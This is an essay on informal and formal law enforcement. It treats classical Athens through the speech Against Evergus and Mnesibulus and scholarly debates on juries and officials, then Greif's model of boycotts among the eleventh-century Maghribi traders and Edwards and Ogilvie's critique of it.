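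*Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, a speech from the 350s BCE, describes two attempts to seize property. Murray also included it in his Demosthenes (1939), though Demosthenes probably did not write it. The speaker, whose name is lost, was a *trierarch*, a rich man who had to maintain a warship at his own expense and command it for a year. Athens urgently needed to send out a fleet, and several former trierarchs had kept equipment that belonged to the city. The city had inscribed their names on a stone as debtors, and officials made the speaker responsible for collecting from two of them, Demochares and Theophemus.

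The speaker took both men to court and won. Demochares then returned his share. Theophemus had offered no defence at the trial, and afterwards he kept out of the way. According to the speaker, he hoped the fleet would sail before anyone could make him return his share. The speaker and other trierarchs complained to the Council, which ordered them by decree to recover the equipment in whatever way they could.

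The speaker went to Theophemus's house with a servant of the magistrates, showed him the decree and called in citizens from the street as witnesses. When Theophemus refused to hand anything over, the speaker took hold of a slave woman to lead her away as security. Theophemus pulled her back. The speaker let go and started to enter the house instead, having checked beforehand that Theophemus had no wife living there. Theophemus punched him in the mouth, and he hit back.

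Each man sued the other for assault. Theophemus's suit came to trial first, and he won with the help of testimony from his brother Evergus and his brother-in-law Mnesibulus. The speaker now owed him damages. The speaker says that Theophemus agreed to extend the deadline, and that a few days after the ship had left, he had the money ready and invited Theophemus to the bank.

Theophemus went to the speaker's pasture instead and took fifty sheep, the shepherd and a slave boy who was carrying a borrowed bronze pitcher. According to *Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, he then broke into the farm with his relatives Evergus and Mnesibulus, who had won no judgment against anyone. The speaker's wife told them that the money was waiting at the bank, that the sheep and slaves were already worth more than the debt, and that the furniture was security for her dowry. They carried off the furniture anyway.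 They also beat the speaker's old nurse, who died a few days later, and were leading his son away as a slave until a neighbour told them who the boy was. A neighbour's slave called in a passer-by, who watched from the next property because he thought it wrong to enter while the owner was away.

The next day the speaker paid the judgment in full in front of witnesses. The speech comes from his later suit against Evergus and Mnesibulus for false testimony. Theophemus's version has not survived, and nobody knows who won. But the jurors must have known how seizures usually went, so the routine parts of the story are more trustworthy than the accusations. A winning litigant could arrive with relatives and choose what to take. No official checked whether he had taken too much, so the victim had to go back to court if he had. The neighbours acted as witnesses, and none tried to stop the raid by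 force.

Virginia Hunter's *Policing Athens* (1994) cites the visit to Theophemus's house as an example of private citizens enforcing the law. Harris objects that the speaker was acting as a public official carrying out a decree. He is right about that visit, but his objection does not apply to the raid on the farm. After two colleagues pointed out that his study omitted the execution of private judgments, Harris conceded the omission in a note.

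### Trials as a source of common knowledge

*Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015), which Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast summarise on OUPblog, applies Hadfield and Weingast's coordination account to Athens. Enforcement depended on many people. A prosecutor needed witnesses and the votes of a majority of the jurors, and the winner of a private suit might need friends to help him seize property.

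According to this argument, all these people learned from trials what the others would condemn. A litigant who wanted to win had to appeal to standards he thought most jurors shared. Several hundred citizens listened to both speeches together, and everyone then learned from the vote which side the majority favoured. New laws also stayed close to existing customs, so citizens did not have to learn an unfamiliar code.

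Fleck and Hanssen's figures give a rough measure of how much jury service Athenians did. The city spent between 20 and 40 talents a year on jurors' pay. A talent was 36,000 obols and a juror received 3 obols a day, so this paid for 240,000 to 480,000 days of service. Athens had between 30,000 and 50,000 male citizens, so the average was roughly 5 to 16 days each per year. Men under thirty could not serve, and some older men never volunteered, so many regular jurors must have sat much more often. Jury service gave these men far more experience of what their neighbours would condemn than most modern citizens have.

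The figures are better evidence that jurors had common knowledge than that private people used it to punish. In the best-attested Athenian penalties, an official collected a fine or the winner of a suit seized the loser's goods, rather than people joining in a boycott as in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Neighbours may also have shunned men whom a jury had condemned, but Lanni points out in *Social Sanctions in Classical Athens* (2023) that historians have hardly studied such sanctions, though they often credit them with keeping order.

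The verdicts may therefore have coordinated prosecutors, witnesses and jurors more than they coordinated boycotts. A citizen considering a public suit had to guess how hundreds of strangers would vote, with 1,000 drachmas at stake, and experience as a juror would have helped him. Carugati (2015), in the dissertation *In law we trust (each other)*, gives officials a substantial role, attributing effective policing to coordination between centralized and decentralized enforcement. On OUPblog, the three collaborators acknowledge that participation on the Athenian scale takes time that the poorest communities today may not be able to spare.

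### How courts punished conduct that nobody had prosecuted

Athens relied on volunteer prosecutors, so many offences were bound to go unpunished because nobody came forward. Lanni (2009), in *Social Norms in the Ancient Athenian Courts*, argues that litigants made up for this by raising their opponents' past misdeeds in court. A man who had got away with neglecting his parents or dodging military service might have it used against him years later in a lawsuit over a loan. Jurors who took such misdeeds into account enforced standards of behaviour that the law at issue did not mention.

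Some invented figures show how this could strengthen deterrence. Suppose a man who neglects his parents has a one in fifty chance of a prosecution that costs him 1,000 drachmas, for an expected cost of 20. He also has a one in four chance of ending up in another lawsuit with 1,000 drachmas at stake. If the story of his parents lowers his chance of winning that lawsuit from 50 to 30 percent, it costs him 200 drachmas on average when the lawsuit happens, which adds 50 to the expected cost of neglect. The total rises from 20 to 70 drachmas, although prosecutions for neglect are as rare as before.

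Lanni developed the idea further in *Law and Order in Ancient Athens*. Athens was too large and diverse for people to watch one another as villagers might, but the courts gave gossip a public use. On this view, the courts kept order mainly by supporting informal pressure, and they often enforced the written laws inconsistently.

*Against Evergus and Mnesibulus* shows a litigant doing what Lanni describes. The speaker accuses Theophemus of habitual greed and of cheating other people by swearing false oaths. He also reminds the jurors of his generosity in supplying his ship's equipment at his own expense on earlier commands. None of this bears on whether the two witnesses lied. Yet he spends much more time on the decree that authorised him and on who struck the first blow, which matters because the person who hits first commits assault. He evidently thought the jurors cared about the legal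 question as well as character.

No one knows how often character decided a verdict, because jurors never explained their votes. The practice also had drawbacks that the calculation above leaves out. An opponent could exaggerate an old story or make one up. If jurors gave such stories much weight, an innocent man with a bad reputation could lose, so obeying the law in question would protect him less.

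### The officials and their power to use force

Harris disputes the idea that private citizens did most of the policing. He points out that the Athenian assembly usually told officials to enforce the laws it passed. Under a law of 375/74 BCE on silver coins, for example, a city-owned slave sat near the bankers' tables and tested coins. He cut counterfeit ones in two and deposited them with the Mother of the Gods, whose shrine served as the city's archive. A merchant who refused a coin that the tester had approved lost all the goods he had on display that day. Officials decided cases worth up to ten drachmas themselves and took larger ones to court. A private citizen could report an offence, but he could not confiscate anything or strike anyone.

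Ten officials supervised the markets, ten inspected weights and measures, and ten looked after the streets and buildings. The city had ten grain inspectors at first and later thirty-five. Officials could impose fines and often took public slaves with them to deal with resistance. Harris concludes that the officials were both administrators and police.

The *Eleven*, whom the city also chose by lot, ran the prison. Citizens brought thieves and kidnappers to them. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, the Eleven executed those who confessed and sent the rest to trial. The prison mostly held people awaiting trial or execution, and long sentences were rare. The city also owned a force of Scythian archers, slaves from the lands north of the Black Sea, who kept order at the assembly and arrested people on an official's command. In one of Aristophanes' comedies, an official orders an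 archer to tie up a prisoner and whip anyone who comes near.

Fourth-century orators put the original number of archers at 300, while later writers give 1,000. In a population of about 250,000, that would be 120 to 400 per 100,000 people, compared with about 300 police officers per 100,000 in many modern countries. These figures make Athens look more heavily policed than it was, because the archers did not investigate crimes or patrol the countryside. The evidence for them also ends early in the fourth century, before most of the surviving court speeches. Harris's three scenes from Aristophanes all date from 425 to 411 BCE.

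Private citizens had limited powers of arrest and search. According to Harris, they could arrest only thieves, kidnappers who enslaved free people, and robbers who stole clothes, and only when the guilt was obvious. A man who wanted to search another's house for stolen goods had to enter naked or in a light tunic, so that he could not plant anything. When the politician Demosthenes seized a suspected spy in a private house without a decree, the assembly ordered the man's release. The Areopagus, a council of former high officials, later investigated and arrested the suspect, who was tortured and put to death.

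Laws and decrees, however, are better evidence of what officials had to do than of what they did. The coin law invited private citizens to report officials who neglected their duties, so its drafters did not expect every official to be diligent. Fleck and Hanssen argue that magistrates who served for one year had little incentive to prosecute. Harris also discusses a street fight between two men and their friends over a boy both men desired. He rightly says that nobody in the story was enforcing the law, but no official arrived to stop the fight either.

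The dispute is easier to settle if we consider each kind of business separately. Officials were active in markets, the army, public debts and suspected treason, and they dealt with criminals whom citizens had caught in the act. In quarrels between private people, they provided a court and left much of the rest to the parties. The article *Wrongdoers and policing in Classical Athens* takes a similar middle position, arguing that crime was probably moderate and the means of repression were limited, but that a whole structure of magistrates existed to enforce the law.

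### Could anyone predict a verdict?

People can use a verdict to guide their behaviour only if they can work out what conduct the jury condemned. Athenian juries gave no reasons, and no jury had to follow an earlier one. If a man accused of assault was acquitted, the jurors might have believed that his opponent hit first, or they might have liked his record as a trierarch. Listeners therefore learned little about when they could hit someone without being convicted.

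Fleck and Hanssen (2019), in *Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens*, describe a trade-off behind such institutions. Firm rules make the future more predictable but make it harder to adjust to new information. Large juries without binding precedents could adjust easily. Whether they were also predictable depends on how much jurors differed and how far a skilful speech could move them.

Suppose that 55 percent of eligible citizens would favour the plaintiff after hearing a case. If one randomly chosen citizen decided it, the plaintiff would win 55 times in 100. On a jury of 501, he would need 251 votes and would get about 276 on average, typically varying by about 11 either way. If the jurors voted independently, he would win about 99 times in 100. A large jury therefore made the verdict depend much less on which citizens were chosen, but it did not protect against a speech that swayed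 all the jurors at once. If the defendant's speech cut the plaintiff's support from 55 to 45 percent, the plaintiff's chance of winning would fall from about 99 percent to about 1 percent. Jurors also shouted during speeches, so their opinions were not entirely independent.

Harris (2022), in *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens*, a review of Carugati's *Creating a Constitution* (2019), believes that written law constrained jurors more than Carugati does. Carugati thinks that jurors relied partly on the statutes and partly on what they believed an average citizen would consider a violation. Harris replies that every case began with a written *plaint* naming the offence, and that jurors had to decide only whether the defendant had broken the relevant law. He adds that litigants cited earlier verdicts to show what a law meant, and that courts appear to have followed those verdicts.

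In *Lawless Populism or Legal Principle?*, Joyce (2020) sides with Harris and describes the oath jurors swore each year. They promised to vote according to the laws, to listen equally to both sides, to use their best judgment where no law applied, and to decide only the matter in the plaint. Joyce calls whether they always kept the oath a secondary question, but it is the main one for predicting verdicts. Litigants spent some of their limited speaking time on an opponent's family life, which they would hardly have done if they had thought every juror would ignore it. Earlier verdicts are known mostly from litigants, who picked the ones that helped them. About a hundred court speeches survive, and in most cases the result is unknown, so nobody can count how often juries followed the statute.

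Harris also objects to how Carugati's book models the courts. The book adapts a method for analysing voters in modern elections and applies it to an invented lawsuit over a proposal to let resident foreigners own land. Harris argues that the city was already granting this right to individuals by decree, so the case could not have come to court. This objection undermines the example more than the general claim that jurors thought about their neighbours' standards. The arguments litigants chose are better evidence for that claim.

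Harris's two main objections affect Hadfield and Weingast's theory in opposite ways. If officials did most of the enforcing, Athens is a poor example of order through private punishment. But if jurors stuck closely to the statutes, their verdicts were clear and stable, as the theory requires of a body that classifies conduct. Lanni's account helps the theory by giving informal pressure a larger role, but hurts it by making verdicts harder to predict. The surviving speeches favour a position in between. Litigants quoted statutes and argued about their terms, so the law clearly mattered, but they also said enough about character to suggest that it could decide a close case.

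### How peaceful was Athens?

Lanni and the three OUPblog writers start from the view that Athens was unusually orderly. The evidence is mostly indirect. Athenian men did not normally carry weapons in the city, and court speeches describe many fist fights but few killings. No crime statistics exist, and Fleck and Hanssen note that even the number of lawsuits is unknown.

The surviving speeches are weak evidence of how often Athenians killed one another. At ten killings a year per 100,000 people, the rate Friedman estimated for the last decades of the Icelandic Commonwealth, a city of 250,000 would have had 25 killings a year, or about 4,650 between 508 and 322 BCE. At two per 100,000, it would have had about 930. The surviving speeches concern only a handful of homicides, which is compatible with either figure. They also come mainly from disputes among people who could afford a speechwriter,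 and a killing among farm slaves would seldom have reached a court.

Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 and again in 404. Ancient writers report that the second regime, known as the Thirty, killed about 1,500 people in less than a year. Spread over the period from 508 to 322, those deaths alone come to about three a year per 100,000 people. Athens recovered quickly, and the restored democracy lasted another eighty years, so there is better evidence that Athens was stable than that it had little violence. Officials, juries and private citizens were all at work at the same time, so the stability does not show which of them was responsible for it.

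### People whom the courts left out

Only male citizens aged thirty or older could serve on juries. On the population figures above, male citizens made up between 12 and 20 percent of the inhabitants. Writers who describe participation in Athenian law as wide mean that it was wide among male citizens.

Joyce explains that women could not bring charges themselves and depended on a husband or another male relative to act for them. Slaves could not sue at all, and courts normally accepted their evidence only if it was obtained under torture. In the quarrel over the ship's equipment, the slave woman at the door had seen who struck first. Neither side could simply call her as a witness, and they argued about whether Theophemus had offered her for torture.

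Foreigners and resident aliens could sue over their own affairs in Athenian courts, but they could not sit on a jury or vote on the laws, and many public suits were open only to citizens. Harris cites inscriptions that show them using the courts in the fifth century, correcting Carugati's claim that special commercial suits in the fourth century gave non-citizens the privilege of defending themselves in court.

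The old nurse who died after the raid on the farm had once been a slave, and the speaker's father had freed her. The speaker asked the official interpreters of sacred law whether he could prosecute the men who had beaten her. They told him the law did not allow it, because she was neither his relative nor his slave.

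## The Maghribi traders and the boycott of dishonest agents

In the eleventh century a group of Jewish merchants traded across the Muslim Mediterranean, from Spain to Syria. Historians call them the Maghribi traders because most had roots in the Maghreb, the part of North Africa west of Egypt. They dealt in flax, silk, spices, olive oil and many other goods, and constantly entrusted their property to colleagues in distant ports. Several rulers governed those ports, and no court had power in all of them. The economic historian Avner Greif argues that the traders kept one another honest by refusing to employ anyone who had cheated one of them.

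Almost everything known about these merchants comes from the Cairo Geniza. Jews traditionally avoid destroying writing that may contain the name of God, so the congregation of a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, put old papers in a storeroom, or *geniza*. These included business letters, accounts and contracts, mostly in Arabic written with Hebrew letters. The historian Moshe Gil published 745 documents by and about traders in 1997, and 73 more in a separate collection on Palestine. Nobody had selected the papers as a record of trade, so a quarrel may survive only in one man's angry letter. Papers that a Muslim judge kept would not normally have ended up in a synagogue.

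### Why a merchant needed an overseas agent

A merchant in Fustat who had flax to sell in Palermo, Sicily, could sail there with it, but he would be gone for months and unable to trade anywhere else. Or he could send it to an *overseas agent*, a trader who handled another merchant's goods abroad. The agent collected the bales from the ship, paid the customs duty, decided when and to whom to sell, and bought something to send back.

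Suppose the agent sells the flax for 60 dinars and writes that it fetched 50. The merchant would find it hard to catch him, because prices changed often and sea water might have spoiled some of the bales. Other correspondents in Palermo could tell the merchant what flax was selling for, which might make him suspicious but would hardly prove theft. A judge in Fustat would have the same difficulty. S. D. Goitein, whose research made the Geniza famous among historians, also found that people escaped their creditors by moving to another country.

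Some merchants and overseas agents were partners under a written contract. More often they had what Goitein called a *formal friendship*, in which two traders in different ports looked after each other's goods without a contract. Either man could end the arrangement at any time. Each usually held some of the other's property, so a victim of theft could punish a dishonest friend without outside help by keeping those goods.

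### The lowest wage that keeps an overseas agent honest

Greif proposed in 1989 that the traders had formed a *coalition*, his term for a group of merchants who hire only one another and jointly refuse to hire a cheat. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) combines a game-theoretical model of this idea with evidence from the letters. In each period of the model, a merchant hires an overseas agent and offers him a wage. The agent can be honest and earn the wage, or steal something worth more. If the merchant discovers the theft, he dismisses the agent.

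The merchant wants to know the lowest wage at which an overseas agent gains more from honesty than from cheating. This wage is higher if there is more to steal, if the agent could earn a good living in some other way, or if he is likely to lose his post by chance, for example because the merchant dies. It is lower if the agent has a high discount factor, meaning that he cares a lot about future dealings. It can also be lower if an honest agent who loses his post can easily find another, but must be higher if a cheat can easily find one too.

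A simplified case shows how much the last point matters. Suppose an overseas agent has no other income and never loses his post by chance. His discount factor is 0.9, and he can steal 10. A wage of 1 each season is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If nobody will hire him again after a theft, a wage of 1 is just enough to keep him honest. If another merchant hires him the next season, he loses only this season's wage by stealing, so the wage has to be 10.

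Between these extremes, the lowest wage is *G* × (1 − *d* × (1 − *q*)), where *G* is the gain from cheating, *d* is the discount factor, and *q* is the chance that an unemployed cheat finds a post in any given later season. With the numbers above, this comes to 1 + 9*q*.

| What happens to a cheat | Lowest wage that keeps an overseas agent honest |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever hires him again | 1 |
| He has one chance in ten of a new post each season | 1.9 |
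| Nobody hires him once the news is out, but it takes a season to spread, so he can steal twice | 1.9 |
| He has one chance in two of a new post each season | 5.5 |
| Another merchant hires him at once | 10 |

At a wage of 10, the merchant pays his overseas agent as much as the agent could have stolen, so he might as well travel with his flax himself. Even an imperfect boycott can therefore make trade profitable when it otherwise would not be. But a boycott depends on people being patient. If the discount factor were 0.5, the wage would have to be 5 even with a perfect boycott.

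The "wage" does not have to be money. In a formal friendship, it was the work that the other man did in return.

### Why other merchants would refuse to hire a cheat

A merchant in Tunisia loses nothing when an overseas agent robs someone in Fustat, so he needs a reason to refuse to hire that agent. In Greif's model, he refuses because he expects other merchants to refuse too. Greif assumes that all overseas agents are equally willing to steal if it pays, so a past theft is not evidence that an agent is less honest than the others.

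If one post in five in the simplified case ended each season through nobody's fault, a wage of 1 would still be enough for an honest overseas agent, because he would find another post at once. A known cheat whom nobody else would hire would never get another post if this one ended by chance, so he would have less to lose by stealing again. A merchant would have to pay him 2.8 to keep him honest, because each later season would count for only 0.72 of the one before it (0.9 × 0.8). The merchant would therefore save 1.8 a season by hiring someone with a clean record.

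If merchants instead expected one another to hire cheats as readily as anyone else, a cheat would cost no more to hire than an honest agent, and nobody would have a reason to avoid him. Boycotting and not boycotting are therefore both stable, as they were for the wool dealer's customers. Unlike those customers, a merchant who joins this boycott saves money immediately, so he is not tempted to leave the boycotting to others.

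Greif adds a rule that if a trader who has cheated does business on his own account, others may cheat him without being punished. If he sends flax to Palermo, his agent can steal it and still find work the next season, so he must pay the agent 10 to stay honest where other merchants pay 1. Most Maghribis acted both as merchants and as overseas agents for others, so an agent who steals risks his own business as well as his wages. Enforcing the rule requires no sacrifice, since robbing the cheat is profitable. An Icelandic outlaw was in a similar position, although people could kill him as well as take his goods.

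The model assumes that a merchant can replace an overseas agent at no cost, but an agent who knew the buyers in Palermo would hardly have been free to replace. If a replacement costs 3, the victim of a theft recovers that within about two seasons by saving 1.8 a season in wages, so he dismisses the thief. If a replacement costs 10, he does better to keep the thief and pay him 2.8, so the theft raises the agent's pay. If nobody else knows about the theft, the victim has even less reason to dismiss the agent. Dismissal wouldn't recover the goods, and the agent needs no higher wage than before because other merchants would still employ him. Greif's boycott therefore depends both on news of the theft spreading and on replacements being easy to find.

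### Three claims about the traders

In a 2011 article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie call this account untenable. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements with overseas agents. But they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement.

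This dispute is easier to judge if we separate three claims: that the traders cared about their reputations, that they punished cheats collectively, and that they formed a closed group. If a merchant refuses to rehire an agent who cheated him but other merchants still employ that agent, reputation matters but there is no collective punishment. Merchants may also punish cheats collectively without forming a closed group, by refusing to employ anyone who cheated a colleague while still employing outsiders. Greif's coalition needs collective punishment and needs membership to be valuable, but he says it can survive some dealings with outsiders.

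### Letters about honour and gossip

The letters leave little doubt that reputation mattered. One trader promised to send another goods if the other had handled their current business correctly. Another complained that letters had reached everyone and disgraced his honour. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, a reply to the first version of Edwards and Ogilvie's paper, Greif (2008) says that he cited the promise of goods only as evidence that past conduct affected future business. A merchant could act on his own experience in this way without a coalition.

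In a third letter, a seller described buyers who refused to pay the agreed price. They eventually paid, and he thought he would have received nothing without "the honor". Edwards and Ogilvie take this to mean the buyers' standing with that particular seller. Greif replies that if only the seller's opinion had mattered, the buyers would not have refused at first. This is a weak argument, since people sometimes haggle with a regular supplier and then reconsider. Greif's reading may still be correct, because honour usually means standing with more than one person. But these men were buyers, and anyone could see whether they had paid, whereas an overseas agent's theft was much harder to see.

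In one letter, Khalluf ben Musa in Palermo was angry with his partner in Alexandria, Yeshua ben Ismail, who had been unable to sell their goods in the Egyptian countryside, where Khalluf had advised him not to sell at all. Khalluf wrote that if he had listened to what people said, he would never have become Yeshua's partner. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the remark casts doubt on the whole idea of collective punishment, because Khalluf had gone into business with Yeshua despite hearing bad reports of him. Greif answers that the quarrel was about Yeshua's performance, so the earlier gossip was probably also about his ability rather than his honesty. He admits that his 2006 book wrongly used the letter as an example of how the traders dealt with accusations of cheating.

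Greif's reading of the quarrel is plausible, and if it is right, the letter is weak evidence for either side. The letter does show that merchants heard opinions about one another and made up their own minds.

### The accusation against Abun

The best evidence for collective punishment is a 1055 letter from Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, to another trader, Hayyim ben Ammar. Someone had accused Abun of embezzlement. Greif wrote in 1989 that the victim was a Maghribi trader, that nobody had charged Abun in court, and that merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him when they heard of the accusation. If so, merchants more than a thousand miles from Jerusalem punished Abun even though he had not wronged them.

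In the first version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie claimed to find six mistakes in Greif's one-sentence summary. They thought that the supposed victim was not a trader, that Abun also owed money to the authorities, and that he had been charged in court. They also thought that the news had reached only Egypt, that only close associates had reacted, and that Hayyim had never done business with Abun.

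Greif bases his answers on the original text. Abun called the victim *al-sheikh*, a title the Maghribis commonly used for important traders, and used it for two known traders in the same letter. The "authority" to whom he owed something was probably God, as Gil suggested in a note. Gil had once placed Hayyim in Alexandria but later published letters showing that he lived in Palermo, including ones from 1055 and 1056. Edwards and Ogilvie's translation also leaves out lines in which Abun complained that Hayyim, who had done business with him before, should have waited to learn more before turning against him.

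Abun named three men who would not correspond with him. Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, and Khalaf ben Salama had answered neither him nor his brother-in-law. The third was Naharay ben Nissim of Fustat, one of the leading Maghribi traders. In Greif's translation, Abun excuses Naharay's silence because Naharay does not want to risk "the public exposure of an answer", and asks only that he read the letters. Edwards and Ogilvie translate the passage to mean that Naharay is afraid of being criticised in Abun's reply.

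The choice between these translations matters because it changes why Naharay didn't answer. He may have feared what Abun would write back and wanted to avoid an unpleasant correspondence. But if he feared being seen to answer, other merchants were watching to see who still dealt with Abun, and he kept quiet because of them, though he might have been willing to hear Abun out. He would then closely resemble Hadfield and Weingast's buyer, who boycotts because others can see whether she does. Greif points out that the traders treated letters as public, so writing to someone announced a willingness to do business with him. This makes Greif's translation fit the situation better, although one sentence is limited evidence.

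Greif is also convincing about where Hayyim lived and his earlier business with Abun, because he cites specific documents. He is less convincing when he infers from the letter's discovery in Fustat that traders must have refused to forward it. The letter could have been lost there, or somebody could have brought it back.

Greif also mentions in passing that Abun's opponents may have gone to a Muslim court to take advantage of the differences between Jewish and Muslim inheritance law. That would suggest that the money belonged to a dead man's estate. Elsewhere in the same reply, Greif rejects many of Edwards and Ogilvie's examples, arguing that estate cases offer little evidence about ordinary dealings with overseas agents. If Abun's case involved an estate, it may be unrepresentative of those dealings too.

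On balance, the letter is good evidence that some merchants shunned a man they had no personal reason to punish, but it does not show that all of them did. Greif agrees that it does not reflect "collective punishment by the entire Maghribi community" and says that the formal model is a simplification. In his view, what matters is that the merchants' response made the penalty for cheating substantially greater than dismissal by the victim alone. The table above suggests that a partial boycott may be enough to deter cheating. Even if a cheat had one chance in ten of a new post each season, a wage of 1.9 would keep an overseas agent honest.

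### How much can a few letters prove?

Greif argues that few letters describe a boycott because, if the threat of a boycott works, overseas agents seldom cheat and merchants seldom have to carry it out. The logic is sound, but the letters would also lack boycotts if merchants never boycotted anyone, so the theory needs support from other kinds of evidence.

Scholars disagree about whether the traders could spread news and act together quickly enough to punish cheats. In the first version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that letters in the eleventh century travelled too slowly for collective punishment, with examples from the edge of the Sahara and from what is now the Spanish-Portuguese border. Greif replies that these were remote places, that news only has to arrive fast enough for the later punishment to matter, and that slow letters would have hampered courts just as much. The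 simplified case supports him, because slow news raises the wage needed to keep an agent honest but doesn't make the boycott useless. The lowest such wage rises from 1 to 1.9 if a cheat can steal from a second merchant before the news arrives, and to 2.71 if he can also steal from a third.

Greif also cites an embargo of Sicily that the Maghribis organised quickly and successfully. It shows that they could act together. But an embargo is easier to agree on than the boycott of a colleague, because everyone knows which ships come from Sicily, while a colleague accused of cheating may be innocent or related to other traders.

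The way the traders organised their businesses is also evidence. Italian merchants often founded family firms that pooled their capital for a long time. Greif argues that such firms are most useful where only the victim punishes a cheat, because an overseas agent then has more to lose if his employer will be around for many years, and a firm can outlive its founder. Where all the traders punish a cheat, the employer's lifespan matters less. Edwards and Ogilvie cite Goitein for the existence of Maghribi family firms, but Goitein concluded that relatives usually worked together while keeping separate accounts. The trader Ibn Awkal's large business did not outlast him. This pattern fits Greif's theory, but a preference for independence could also explain it, as could inheritance rules that divided a dead man's capital among his heirs.

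### What the traders used courts for

A boycott would have been largely unnecessary if the courts usually dealt with dishonest overseas agents. Greif therefore went through the 745 documents in Gil's 1997 edition and found 29 court documents. Thirteen concerned the estates of dead traders, four were about private matters such as the freeing of a slave, and six were contracts for partnerships or debts. Only three recorded a dispute with an overseas agent, and the other three might have resulted from one. At most six of the 745 documents, or 0.8 percent, therefore came from such disputes.

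He also read a sample of 83 documents, every tenth one in Gil's two collections. Sixteen mentioned some kind of legal action, but only one of these involved a dispute with an overseas agent among the Maghribis, and it was one of the three disputes he had already counted. About a third of the sample mentioned debt collection, usually because somebody was short of cash and paying late.

Estates dominate the court records because merchants had to settle them there. Jewish law fixed how an estate was divided, and the Muslim authorities expected Jewish courts to look after the property of Jews who died away from home. Greif is right that a merchant who went to court over a dead colleague's goods was not choosing courts over reputation. But these courts must have made trade less risky. A merchant in Fustat could more easily leave goods with an elderly friend in Palermo if he knew that a court there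 would settle the friend's estate.

The figure of 0.8 percent makes disputes with overseas agents look less likely to reach court than they were, because most business letters concern prices and shipments and involve no dispute. Greif notes that about five percent of the letters mention a dispute of any kind, which would be about 37 of the 745. The three to six court documents about overseas agents amount to one for every six to twelve of those letters. The comparison is rough, since several letters may concern the same quarrel and many quarrels had nothing to do with overseas agents, but it suggests that going to court was uncommon rather than almost unheard of. If the threat of a boycott can deter cheating even when merchants rarely carry it out, the threat of a lawsuit can too.

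In her 2005 doctoral dissertation, which Greif uses extensively, Jessica Goldberg measured how much of the merchants' writing was about legal action. It made up just over one percent of the text in a random sample of 15 percent of about 900 documents. Greif reports in a footnote that she found even less about the risk that an overseas agent would misbehave. If the amount of writing shows what merchants cared about, they worried about cheating even less than about lawsuits. They wrote much more about choosing capable people to work with.

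#### Contracts and the right to sue

Goldberg's figures also show that the traders seldom relied on written contracts. In passages where she could identify the kind of arrangement, 75 percent of the text concerned formal friendships and 25 percent concerned partnerships. These figures refute the statement in the first version of Edwards and Ogilvie's paper that business associations between Maghribi traders generally had a legal contract. They do not show that punishment was collective, because two friends who held each other's goods could deter each other without anyone else's help.

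Even a written contract did not always allow a merchant to sue. In about a third of the partnership contracts, according to Greif, the merchant declared his overseas agent as trustworthy as two valid witnesses, which gave up some or all of his right to challenge the agent in court. In one contract, the merchant also freed his partner from having to swear an oath or face a religious ban. If partnerships made up 25 percent of the traders' arrangements, as Goldberg's figure has it, and a third of them had such clauses, only about a sixth of all arrangements were contracts with full legal protection.

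The clauses in which merchants gave up the right to sue suggest that courts could cause trouble for an overseas agent, since a merchant would hardly have bothered to give up a worthless right. They also suggest that some merchants gave up this protection to recruit someone they trusted. Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman, a historian of Jewish law and commerce, thinks the immunity these clauses gave agents had limits.

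Ackerman-Lieberman's 2007 dissertation collected 105 legal documents that mention partnerships, about 35 percent of which concern long-distance trade. Greif found only two that might involve misconduct by an overseas agent. In one, a merchant appointed someone to collect a late payment from a former associate abroad. In the other, a merchant accused his overseas agent of cheating him and considered suing, but did not. In *The Business of Identity* (2014), Ackerman-Lieberman argues that Jewish merchants often followed Jewish law when they drew up partnerships, instead of adopting their Muslim neighbours' practice. If so, law helped define what partners owed each other even when they did not intend to go to court.

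#### Three disputes that reached a court

In one of the three certain cases in Gil's edition, a partner who had acted as overseas agent kept promising for ten years to pay what he owed, until the merchant went to court. Greif takes the delay as a sign of how expensive lawsuits were, and he concedes that reputation failed in this case. It seems unlikely that the debtor could have delayed this long if his colleagues were ready to boycott him, unless the merchant kept the matter to himself.

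In the second case, a trader's brother, who was also his overseas agent, borrowed money for a failing alchemy business. The Muslim authorities confiscated the trader's goods to pay the brother's debt. The brother fled, came back, bribed the authorities to release the goods and then embezzled them. The trader sued him in a Jewish court, but the outcome is unknown. The third case ended after several hearings, when community leaders proposed a compromise.

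Public force was thus available in the ports, although it did not always help the person who had been wronged. Edwards and Ogilvie point to soldiers who came to collect a debt from a trader. According to Greif, the crew of a Muslim ship, who had taken delivery of some flax late, sent the soldiers when the Maghribi trader delayed paying them. In another case, creditors took a merchant who owed 4,000 dinars before the sultan of al-Mahdiyya, in Tunisia, who decided whose claims came first. The debtor was probably a Muslim, but one of the creditors was a Maghribi trader who had sold him flax. Such debts were much easier to prove than an overseas agent's false report about prices. On the existing evidence, courts and rulers helped traders collect debts and settle estates, but only occasionally dealt with a dishonest overseas agent.

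### Whom the traders hired

Greif argues that the Maghribis rarely used overseas agents from outside their group. Only two of the 97 traders associated with Naharay were Muslims. Ackerman-Lieberman's 105 documents mention three partnerships with Muslims, all in industry rather than overseas trade. In the first version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie cited a historian who described a "whole army" of Jewish and Muslim agents serving Ibn Awkal. Greif checked the documents and found three people with Muslim names, two of whom may not have been overseas agents.

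These figures count against the claim of numerous associations with outsiders, but they are less useful as evidence of a coalition. A Jewish merchant might prefer a Jewish overseas agent because they wrote in the same script, rested on the same day and could use the same courts. Letters to Muslims, which would normally have been in Arabic script, were also less likely to end up in a synagogue.

The comparison with other Jews is more informative, since they shared the merchants' religion and courts. Greif says the Maghribis seldom used Jewish overseas agents from outside their group, although they lived among other Jews and dealt with them in other matters. Gil also describes the merchants as a separate and well-defined group within the Jewish population. This supports the view that the group had a recognisable membership, but its members may have preferred to deal with relatives and old acquaintances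 without having agreed to boycott anyone. Greif's theory requires only that membership be valuable enough for a trader to fear losing it, not that the group ban outsiders completely.

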